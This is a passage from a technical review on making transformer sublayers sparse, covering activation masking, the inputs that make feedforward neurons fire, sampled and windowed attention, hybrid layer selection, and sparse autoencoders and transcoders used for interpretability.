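Older transformers use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. Liu and colleagues report that about 95 percent of the hidden neurons in such models are zero on a typical token. Top-k masking that keeps 5 percent of neurons would therefore change almost nothing, because it would mostly replace zeros with zeros. A damage curve that stays flat down to that point shows how many neurons fire, which was already visible from the activations.

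SiLU, the activation function in many gated sublayers, outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Mistral, Gemma and Llama models have therefore largely lost the natural sparsity of ReLU models. Its own remedy is to train a model with top-k masking built in. Masking any neuron in a gated model removes something from the output. If the curve is flat, the model can do without many small contributions, which only the intervention could have shown.

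The evidence conflicts on how much performance falls as more neurons are switched off. When Song and colleagues switched off over 60 percent of the neurons in OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model, it lost less than 5 percent of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of physical common sense. Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost much more with under 20 percent of their neurons off. But *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to TEAL from a different group, removed the 70 percent of neurons with the smallest activations, and perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of the models tested.

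One difference is which number they rank. Song and colleagues record the output of the activation function, which in Llama is only the gate value, $\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})$, and not its product with the second value, $xW_{\text{in}}$. The Prox experiments include two older methods that each rank by one of these factors. Their sparsity figures count computation saved, but converting these into shares of neurons removed gives a nearly like-for-like comparison of average benchmark scores:

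| Neurons ranked by | Share removed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0% | 76.1 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Gate value | 60% | 59.6 | 65.9 | 76.4 |
| Second value | 60% | 73.6 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Estimate of the product | about 62% | 75.7 | 69.7 | 77.6 |

Ranking neurons by the gate value lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points, while ranking them by the estimated product lowers it by 0.4. An experimenter who used the gate value would conclude that this model needs most of its neurons. For Llama-3-8B the gap is only about 4 points, so the choice of ranking value can't account for all of the damage Song and colleagues saw. Their masks also cover attention heads, which may explain some of the rest.

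### Which matrices and layers tolerate masking

TEAL applies thresholds to the inputs of all seven weight matrices in a layer, four in the attention sublayer and three in the feedforward sublayer. Masking the input to $W_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron masking described above. For $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$, the mask removes entries of the vector that the sublayer reads from the stream.

A greedy search divides the masking among the seven matrices. It starts with no masking. At each step, it tries masking slightly more of each matrix's input in turn, measures the squared error in the layer's output, and keeps the change that adds the least error, until it reaches the target. In every layer of Llama-3-70B, the search masked the input of $W_{\text{out}}$ the most, then that of $W_{\text{gate}}$, and that of $W_{\text{in}}$ the least.

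The shapes of the activations offer an explanation. Hidden activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, while the inputs to the sublayer look Gaussian. If a fraction $p$ of the smallest entries goes, a Laplace-distributed vector retains

$$q(p) = \frac{1-p}{2}\,(a^2 + 2a + 2), \qquad a = -\ln(1-p)$$

of its squared size. At $p=0.7$, that is 87.9 percent, whereas a Gaussian vector would retain about 78 percent. The formula comes from the Prox paper, which adds that squared size alone does not determine the error in the output.

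Within the attention sublayer, 50 to 60 percent of the output matrix's input could be masked in the first and last layers, and 80 to 90 percent in the middle. These figures can't be used to compare layers, because TEAL gives every layer the same total sparsity. A high figure for one matrix means only that masking its input did the least harm within that layer.

The effect on the whole model depends on how one measures it. For the two Llama-3 models, Liu and colleagues report the following, with accuracy averaged over six benchmarks:

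| Share removed, all matrices | 8B perplexity | 8B accuracy | 70B perplexity | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.87 | 68.1 | 2.93 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 67.7 | 3.02 | 80.2 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 66.2 | 3.52 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 63.4 | 4.30 | 78.3 |
| 65% | 9.06 | 52.6 | 6.29 | 73.1 |

When 50 percent is removed, the larger model's accuracy drops by less than half as many points as the smaller one's. But its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rises about three times as much (0.38 against 0.13). Szatkowski and colleagues, like others, report that larger models tolerate more masking. That finding holds for benchmark accuracy but can fail for the full distribution over next tokens.

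The harm from masking also depends on token position. Masking the second half of a prompt did about as much harm as masking everything except the first few tokens, but masking those first tokens as well did clearly more. Liu and colleagues link this to the unusually large attention weights that later positions give to the start of a text.

Nobody knows which neurons will be large until the model has computed them. Prox therefore estimates the activations with little computation, using compressed copies of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ and only part of the input, and then computes the selected neurons exactly. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated selection overlapped with the true one by 82 percent. At 70 percent of computation saved, the model scored 68.6, compared with 63.3 for TEAL and 76.1 unmasked. When Prox kept the same selection but passed on the estimated activations instead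 of the exact ones, the score fell to 44.3. Errors in the selection thus lowered the score far less than errors in the selected neurons' values.

Szatkowski and colleagues do report sparsity by layer for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked text over several passes. The early and late layers reached higher sparsity than the middle ones. However, they applied the same $p$ to every layer, so this shows where activity is concentrated in few neurons, not where masking neurons does the least harm. The model's overall critical sparsity for hidden neurons also varied with the task. It was 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83 percent on PIQA, the physical common-sense test that Song and colleagues used.

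### What makes a neuron fire

Masking can also apply to what a neuron receives. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, ask how many earlier components determine whether a given feedforward neuron is active. Because the stream is a sum, the neuron's input before the nonlinearity is one too:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s \,\langle w_i, u_s\rangle + b_i$$

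Here $s$ runs over the earlier hidden neurons, the channels of the attention outputs, the token embedding and constant terms. Component $s$ has activation $c_s$ and writes along the vector $u_s$, while $w_i$ contains the input weights of neuron $i$. $Z$ is the divisor from normalisation and $b_i$ a constant. The relevance score is the variance of each term across tokens:

$$R_{s \to i} = \langle w_i, u_s\rangle^2 \;\text{Var}(c_s/Z)$$

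A component scores high if its activation varies and it writes in a direction the neuron reads. A component with constant activation scores zero, because replacing its activation with the average would change nothing. The scores can be computed from the weights and activation statistics from sample text, without any training.

For every feedforward neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-scoring components and the token embedding, and replaced all other activations with their averages. They call the share kept the "sparsity level". They then used the altered $z_i$ to predict on which tokens the neuron is active (its original activation exceeds 0.5), and scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random active case gets a higher value than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5.

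Keeping 5 percent gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25 percent gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. In the first layer, even 1 percent was nearly enough, because the token embedding largely determines which neurons fire. Qwen2.5-0.5B varied more with depth than the GPT-2 models, and its middle layers were the hardest to reproduce.

Five percent is still about 2,150 inputs for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, which receives input from 43,008 earlier neurons and attention channels. Few of the selected inputs are active on any one token. When Knittel and Pfister also averaged out all but the most active 5 percent of neurons in each earlier layer, the results hardly changed.

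The selected components came disproportionately from the layers just before the target neuron. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost none came from the first attention sublayer. For several models, the alignment between $w_i$ and $u_s$ worked nearly as well as the full score, while variance alone did much worse.

This first test altered only one neuron's input. A second test applied the masks to all feedforward neurons in all layers at once, so that errors passed from layer to layer, and measured perplexity. Masking even a random 25 percent of the inputs raised perplexity noticeably, while masking the same share chosen by relevance left it almost unchanged.

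As the share of inputs kept shrinks, errors accumulate, and choosing inputs separately for each neuron loses its advantage over keeping the same high-variance components for all neurons. The advantage disappeared between 10 and 5 percent in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15 percent in the two larger ones, and between 25 and 15 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 5 percent figure from the single-neuron test therefore does not apply to a whole model running on sparse inputs.

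Knittel and Pfister state that both tests show the selected components are sufficient but don't show they are necessary. They also state that the shares are upper bounds, since a better selection might be smaller. A different set of inputs might work equally well. To test necessity, one would average out the selected components and keep the others. If the neuron still fired on the right tokens, the information would have been available elsewhere in the stream.

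### Swapping only a few neurons

A mask can also limit a swap. Instead of replacing the sublayer's whole output with one from a donor prompt, the experimenter replaces the activations of a small set $K$ of neurons:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \sum_{u \in K} \big(n_u^{\text{donor}} - n_u\big)\, w_u$$

Each neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. The score estimates the effect of swapping the activation, and the neurons with the highest scores form $K$. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, even if its gradient is large, or if its activation differs but doesn't affect the answer.

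One researcher tried this on Gemma-2-2B in about 20 hours of exploratory work. The main test used a single pair of prompts, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with San Francisco. On the Dallas prompt, the logit of "Sacramento" was initially 6.15 below that of "Austin". Swapping high-scoring neurons in layer 19 reduced the gap to 0.43, a change of 5.7 compared with the 7.7 predicted from the gradients. In further runs with neurons from several layers, the answer flipped in 9 of 12 settings, sometimes with only five neurons from the last eight layers. Swapping random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the differences reversed the result.

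The comparison with random neurons is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 feedforward neurons, and the ranking selects those with the largest predicted effect on exactly this pair of answers. This search would find a few influential neurons even if none had a particular role in recalling capitals. Using the wrong donor prompt weakened the effect only moderately, so part of the effect does not depend on the city. Testing whether the same neurons matter for other states would take many more prompt pairs.

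## Making an attention sublayer sparse

An attention head computes a weighted average over token positions, so an experimenter can make it sparse by dropping positions from that average, much as masking a feedforward sublayer drops neurons from a sum. The queries, keys and values stay the same. Three ways of choosing which positions to keep work on a trained model without retraining.

### Truncating and sampling

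Top-k attention keeps the $k$ positions with the largest weights and rescales those weights to sum to one. Windowed attention keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, whatever their weights. Sampling draws $S$ positions, each with probability equal to its attention weight, and takes the unweighted average of their value vectors.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three positions whose values are 1, 2 and 10. Full attention gives 2.2. Top-1 attention gives 1 on every run. A single sampled key gives 1, 2 or 10, which averages 2.2 over many runs, with a variance of

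$$0.6\,(1-2.2)^2 + 0.3\,(2-2.2)^2 + 0.1\,(10-2.2)^2 = 6.96$$

Top-1 attention is biased here, with an error of −1.2 on every run, so averaging repeated runs doesn't help. Sampling is unbiased but noisy, and averaging $S$ independent samples reduces its variance to $6.96/S$. It needs five samples to get a lower expected squared error than top-1 attention's 1.44.

For any fixed set of positions, the error from truncation is

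$$\tilde{o} - o = (1-m)\,(\mu_{\text{kept}} - \mu_{\text{dropped}})$$

where $m$ is the total weight of the kept positions and the two $\mu$ are the weighted average values of the kept and dropped positions. A window that keeps only the first and last positions in the example drops 30 percent of the weight, yet it gives 2.29, because the dropped value is close to the average of the other two. The share of attention weight that a mask keeps is therefore an unreliable guide to the damage.

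Truncation does worst when much of the weight is spread thinly. Suppose one position has half the weight and 5,000 others share the rest equally. Top-64 attention keeps the large one and 63 of the small ones, and rescaling then gives the large one nearly 99 percent of the weight. Sampling 64 keys in proportion to weight instead draws about half of them from the 5,000, so the estimate still reflects their average value.

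*Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (Lee, Delacour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in Llama-3.1-8B. It also tests stratified sampling, which divides the total attention weight into $S$ equal slices and draws one key from each. With two samples in the example above, the first slice contains only the value 1, and the variance falls from 3.48 to 2.76. The table covers GSM8K, grade-school maths problems whose prompts and answers together average about 340 tokens, and two tests with prompts of 8,192 tokens.

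| Task | Keys per query ($k$ or $S$) | Top-k | Independent sampling | Stratified sampling | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16 | 62.9 | 5.5 | 39.1 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 76.1 | 63.6 | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Finding the most frequent words | 64 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.5 |
| Questions that combine several passages | 64 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

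On the short problems, noise did far more harm than bias at small budgets. On the long prompts, stratified sampling did better, though only the gap on frequent words is larger than the paper's confidence intervals. Counting words is also likely to spread the relevant weight over many positions. Sampling read fewer positions, since it can draw the same key repeatedly. In a separate measurement on 8,192-token prompts, 64 stratified samples covered 21 distinct keys on average, or 0.26 percent of the positions.

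A model's output can be biased even when the head's output is unbiased. Suppose a later neuron computes how far the head's output exceeds 5, and returns 0 otherwise. With full attention, the head outputs 2.2, so the neuron returns 0. With one sampled key, the neuron returns 5 in a tenth of the runs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. Noise in one layer can therefore shift what later layers compute, even after averaging over many runs.

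### One sampled key in one layer

Lee and colleagues also used sampling to test layers separately. They cut one layer to $S=1$, so that each query reads a single random position there, and kept all other layers at a fixed number of samples, which was 16 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) and 256 in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). They measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

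In the DeepSeek model, layers 12 to 18 were highly sensitive, while the early and final layers were much less so. In Llama, only the first layer was extremely sensitive. The results for individual layers appear only in a plot, and the two models have different baselines. DeepSeek starts at 79.0 on GSM8K with 16 samples in every layer, well below its 88.8 with full attention, so noise from the other layers already affects its answers. Llama starts at 75.6, much closer to its 78.1 with full attention. Lee and colleagues report similar patterns at other budgets.

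Sensitivity in this test does not measure importance alone, because cutting every layer to one key does not add the same amount of noise to each. For a head with weights $a_j$, value vectors $v_j$ and full output $o$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert^2$$

In the three-position example, a single sample would have a variance of 0.81 if the weights were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 16.2 if they were equal. A layer whose heads concentrate on one position therefore barely changes under the test, however much the model depends on it, while a layer that averages over many positions is disturbed much more. Lee and colleagues connect the result for Llama's first layer with earlier findings that attention in shallow layers is spread widely. They also measure sampling variance on long prompts, but they average it over layers, so their figures can't be used to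 correct the comparison.

As a check, they let an algorithm distribute a limited number of samples among DeepSeek's 28 layers. The total was 224, or eight per layer. The algorithm draws a random allocation, runs the model on 16 GSM8K questions and records the fraction $r$ of correct answers. It then updates one score per layer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,(s - Np)$$

Here $s$ lists the samples each layer received, $N$ is 224, $p$ gives the shares that the current scores imply, $b$ is the average reward and $\alpha$ is the step size. A layer's share rises if it received more samples than expected in an allocation with an above-average reward. The actual update averages this change over all newly tested allocations.

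After 501 updates, GSM8K accuracy was 66.1 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for eight samples in every layer. Accuracy on MMLU, which the algorithm had not trained on, also rose, from 44.6 to 48.9 percent, so the allocation probably doesn't suit only GSM8K. Doubling the budget to 16 samples in every layer raised GSM8K accuracy further, to 79.0 percent.

The learned allocation favoured the first and middle layers. Lee and colleagues call this a striking match with the one-key test, but in that test they describe DeepSeek's early layers as tolerant. The descriptions are compatible if the first layer is an exception among the early ones. The experiments also differ in method, because the one-key test cuts a layer from 16 samples to 1, while the learned allocation redistributes samples when every layer has too few.

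A layer can rank high in both experiments because the model is sensitive to errors there or because the layer's attention is widely spread, so even a perfect match would not show that the sensitive layers are the important ones. If one sample in layer $l$ has noise $\sigma_l^2$, errors there affect the answer with strength $c_l$, and errors from different layers add, then the one-key test causes damage proportional to $c_l\sigma_l^2$. The allocation that minimises total damage gives each layer samples in proportion to $\sigma_l\sqrt{c_l}$, the square root of the same quantity.

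### A learned gate between full and windowed attention

Windowed attention adds no random noise and tests a narrower question, whether a head needs information from the middle of a long text. The window includes the first tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, because later positions give them large weights.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, look for the heads that cannot work with a window. They compute both versions of each head and mix the outputs with a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

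$$\text{head}_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j}\,\text{full}_{i,j} + (1-\alpha_{i,j})\,\text{window}_{i,j}$$

All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates. The training loss is the squared difference between the final hidden states of the gated and original models, plus a penalty of $0.05\sum|\alpha_{i,j}|$ that pushes every gate towards zero. A gate stays open only if closing it would increase the squared difference by more than it reduces the penalty.

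The training text matters because a model can predict most words in ordinary prose from the words just before them. Xiao and colleagues therefore hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long book text, ask the model to repeat them at the end, and measure the difference in hidden states only on the passkey tokens. The window during training contains the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. In an ablation on Mistral-7B, gates trained this way identified the necessary heads much better than gates trained on ordinary next-word prediction. They also identified them better than attention patterns did, which don't reflect the value vectors or how later layers use the output.

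After 2,000 training steps, heads with gate values above a cutoff keep full attention and the others use the window. With 25 percent of its heads on full attention, Llama-2-7B found a sentence hidden in a long text about as well as the original model. Llama-3-8B needed 50 percent. The experimenters choose these shares by setting the cutoff, so the method ranks heads but does not determine how many need full attention. Llama-3-8B may need a higher share because several of its query heads share one set of keys and values. One gate covers the whole group, so the group must keep full attention if any of its heads needs distant tokens.

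Which heads keep full attention can matter more than how much of the text the model retains overall. In Llama-3-70B, accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell only from 47.9 to 47.1 percent when half the key-value heads kept full attention. It fell to 5.6 percent when every head was given a window with the same total memory. The difference barely showed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the uniform window lowered accuracy by only about two points.

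A head with a closed gate may still be important, because it still runs on its window and the model may fail without its output. Because the gates are trained together, the penalty favours closing one gate and keeping the other open when two heads retrieve the same distant information and either is enough. Windowing each head separately would make both look dispensable.

### Choosing which layers keep full attention

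Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers and use a more efficient form in the rest. Designers often space the full-attention layers evenly, but they can also choose them by swapping one layer at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

*NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes attention sparse in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, without retraining it. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, which its human authors reviewed. The procedure starts with windowed attention in every layer, restores full attention in one layer, and measures how far the loss on the correct answer falls. The window covers 2,048 tokens plus the first ten, and it applies only while the model processes the prompt, so answer tokens can attend to everything.

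Restoring the best single layer, number 15, lowered the loss by only 0.011. Yet the choice of nine layers made a large difference on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations:

| Layers with full attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| Every second layer (18) | 65.0% |
| Nine chosen by loss | 64.6% |
| Nine evenly spaced | 54.2% |
| Nine chosen from attention patterns | 38.2% |

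Tang and colleagues try to rule out that the scores reflect general sensitivity rather than a need for distant tokens. They repeat the ranking on prompts of 1,500 tokens and find a rank correlation of only 0.306 with the original. But the 2,048-token window covers the entire short prompt, so windowed and full attention are equivalent and the true scores are all zero. The short-prompt ranking can contain little besides numerical error, and a low correlation with it is not evidence for or against general sensitivity. A better control would disturb each layer on the same long prompts in a way unrelated to distance.

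Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, apply the same one-layer swap to linear attention. Softmax attention keeps every earlier key and value, while linear attention compresses them into a matrix of fixed size:

$$S_t = M_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = q_t^{\top} S_t$$

The matrix $M_t$ controls how much of the earlier content remains. The replacement is not sparse and needs training before it works, so the scores measure how replaceable a layer is. Li and colleagues first train a copy of the model with linear attention in every layer to imitate the original. They then put softmax attention back into one layer, briefly train the copy again, and measure the KL divergence from the original's predictions. The final hybrid keeps softmax attention in the layers whose restoration leaves the smallest divergence. An earlier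 method, SMART, also scores layers by the change in KL divergence, but it prioritizes sensitive layers near the input and output and spaces the rest almost evenly.

Li and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, starting with softmax attention everywhere and converting the layers that did least harm. The rankings can differ enormously, both from each other and from the ranking that comes from bypassing attention in one layer and measuring perplexity. Layer numbers in the table start at 0, and rank 1 means most important:

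| Model and layer | Bypassing its attention | Converting it to linear | Restoring its softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), layer 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 14 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers), layer 1 | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 20 | 28 | 9 | 1 |

Bypassing the attention in Qwen's layer 1 does great damage, but linear attention can replace it after training, so the model depends on that sublayer without needing softmax attention there. A layer's score also depends on whether the other layers use softmax or linear attention. In Llama, converting layer 0 to linear attention does more harm than converting any other layer when the rest use softmax, but restoring its softmax attention helps little when the rest are linear, possibly because later layers need softmax attention to use layer 0's output. As with patching in two directions, restoring layers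 one at a time can miss those that help only in combination, and converting them one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other.

Selecting layers by restoration worked better than selecting them by conversion or by the bypass ranking. On RULER, a set of long-prompt tests that mostly require retrieving information, hybrids with softmax attention in a quarter of their layers scored 0.754 for Llama and 0.863 for Qwen when the layers were selected by restoration. The scores were 0.495 and 0.826 with conversion, and 0.501 and 0.510 with the bypass ranking. For Qwen, even spacingGave 0.690, which was better than the bypass ranking. The original models scored 0.893 and 0.917. On short common-sense questions, the number of softmax layers hardly mattered, and even one was nearly enough. The ranking therefore reflects attention's contribution to retrieval from long texts, not to every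 task.

The highest-ranked layers also depend on the replacement. Li and colleagues ran the selection with two kinds of linear attention, gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention. In Qwen, about six of the nine chosen layers were the same in both runs. A hybrid built with gated linear attention scored 0.692 on RULER when the layers were chosen using gated linear attention, and 0.841 when they were chosen using gated DeltaNet. Scoring layers separately therefore did not find the best set, even for the replacement used in the scoring.

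*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) takes a different approach and trains simple classifiers to read the task's answer from a layer's hidden states. With $A_{\text{full}}$ as the classifier's accuracy on full attention, the harm from replacing a layer is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{linear}} + A_{\text{cross}}}{2A_{\text{full}}}$$

$A_{\text{linear}}$ is the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the linear version, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier applied to the linear version. If the full, linear and cross accuracies are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.45, the harm is 0.28. In this case, the linear version keeps most of the information but encodes it differently, which may prevent later layers from using it. The score does not measure whether later layers use the information.

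*Distill-then-Replace* also notes that replacing one layer changes the role of the others, so a layer's score can be out of date once another layer is replaced. Rescoring the remaining layers after each choice would partly address this problem. Choosing nine of 36 layers this way would take 288 scoring runs instead of 36, whereas testing every possible set would take about 94 million.

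## Replacing a sublayer with a learned sparse model

Researchers had to train linear attention before it could replace softmax attention. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also need training, but researchers use them to explain a model rather than to speed it up. Each has far more hidden units than the part of the model it imitates, and only a few are active on any token. Masking the model's own neurons also gives a sparse sublayer, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each unit of the learned substitute responds to only one.

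### Rebuilding an activation or a computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ and rebuilds it from a small number of learned vectors. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $h$ to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

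$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(h)$$

where $S$ penalises active features. The top-k version needs no penalty because $k$ already fixes their number.

To splice the SAE into the model, the experimenter overwrites $x$ with $\hat{x}$ during the forward pass. The original sublayers still have to run first because the SAE needs $x$ as its input. The SAE therefore describes a sublayer's output but not how the sublayer computed it.

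A transcoder reads the input of a feedforward sublayer and predicts its output, so it can take over the computation itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, use the form

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

and train it to minimise the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $\text{FFN}(x)$. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is an ordinary linear map that they added because it improved the fit. It is always on, so only part of this substitute is sparse.

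### Loss recovered

Neither training objective involves the model's predictions. The usual way to check them is to compare the loss after splicing with the loss of the unaltered model and the loss under zero ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A perfect splice scores 100 percent, and one that does as much damage as zeroing the activation scores 0.

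Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and splicing in an SAE raises it to 3.4. If the SAE reconstructs the entire residual stream, zero ablation erases everything the earlier layers computed and could raise the loss to 11.0, about what uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens would give. Loss recovered is then $(11.0 - 3.4)/(11.0 - 3.0)$, or 95 percent, even though perplexity has risen from 20 to 30, a serious loss of ability for a language model. If the same rise of 0.4 came from splicing one feedforward sublayer, and zeroing that sublayer gave a loss of only 3.5, loss recovered would be 20 percent.

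*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) avoids the ablation baseline by dividing the added loss by the clean loss, which gives 13 percent in both cases. The added loss can also be expressed as the reduction in training compute that would have caused it. EleutherAI, a research group, cites a GPT-4 result in which splicing in an SAE with 16 million features raised the loss as much as cutting the model's training compute by 90 percent would have.

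### The error term

Whatever the learned model misses is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Adding it back after the splice restores $x$ exactly, so the output cannot change. This is useful when the aim is to test a single feature. Switching off feature $j$, with activation $h_j$ and vector $d_j$, then gives

$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x} - h_j d_j + e = x - h_j d_j$$

The intervention removes that feature's vector and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Without $e$, the test would mix the feature's effect with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

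Leaving the error out tests whether the features are enough by themselves, and often they are not. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a method that builds explanations from SAE features, needed about 100 features to account for most of a subject–verb agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But the features work only alongside the error terms, which nobody has interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupts the model.

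### Reconstruction error against random error

In an early 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities far more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. If only the size of the error mattered, the two replacements should have had the same effect. One worrying explanation was that SAEs systematically lose something the model depends on.

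In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) traced much of the gap to the random errors, which were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's output responds to only 40 of the stream's 768 directions. A uniformly random error has, on average, about 5 percent of its squared length in those 40 directions. If they contain half the variance of real activations, an error that varies as the activations do has about 50 percent there. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the squared length in those directions, so the second error would produce about ten times as much divergence.

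Their new baseline drew two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. Its KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction, and nearly the same in layer 6. An earlier attempt at a more realistic baseline had moved the activation towards another activation, which does extra damage because it also subtracts part of the original. Engels and colleagues summarize this follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, but this overstates the evidence, since Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers that they could not explain.

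Engels and colleagues found structure in the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the activation $x$ explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, the part that the map could not predict stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider with the number of active features fixed, so a bigger dictionary may never remove it. When they inserted the two parts of the error into the model separately, each raised the loss in proportion to its size, so neither is especially harmful for its size.

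*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces one source of error to extremely large values in the residual stream, which occur on a few tokens and which the model uses for attention sinks. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE with 64 active features uses about 63 of them to rebuild these values. The paper instead passes the dominant direction through unchanged and has the SAE rebuild only the rest. This improved reconstruction, and in GPT-2 about 84 percent of the improvement came from ordinary tokens, so the large values had distorted the features for those tokens too.

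### A sublayer rewritten in words

To replace a sublayer with something a person could interpret, Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder on the sixth feedforward sublayer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Splicing it in raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint 25 percent of the way through training. Splicing in an SAE trained on the residual stream of the same layer raised the loss further, to that of a checkpoint at 10 percent.

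A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used the explanation and the text to estimate how active the feature should be on the last token. When these estimates replaced the transcoder's own activations for every feature, the loss matched that of a checkpoint 10 to 15 percent of the way through training, about the same as setting the sublayer's output to zero.

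The explanations failed mainly because they were too broad. If each explanation wrongly marks its feature as active on just 1 percent of the tokens where it is inactive, about 330 features will seem active on each token when only 32 should be. The measured error rate was about 20 percent, which would mean more than 6,500 features. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also turned off many features that Llama had correctly marked as active.

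The comparison with zero ablation is harder to interpret because Paulo and Belrose treat a predictor that marks every feature as inactive as equivalent to zeroing the sublayer. But according to their formula, a transcoder with no active features still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$. If the simulated version kept that term, it did no better than true zero ablation despite this advantage.

### Replacing every feedforward sublayer

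Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the feedforward sublayers of a model at once. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

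JumpReLU passes a value through if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

In the full replacement model, these reconstructions replace every feedforward output, while attention runs as usual. The largest version for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. Errors accumulate because each layer receives a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training.

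That figure depends on the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out trivial tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 50 percent figure without mentioning this filter. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own memory tasks. The paper concludes that a poor transcoder is not the reason it found no circuit for one of the tasks at that size, but two models can predict the same token through different computations.

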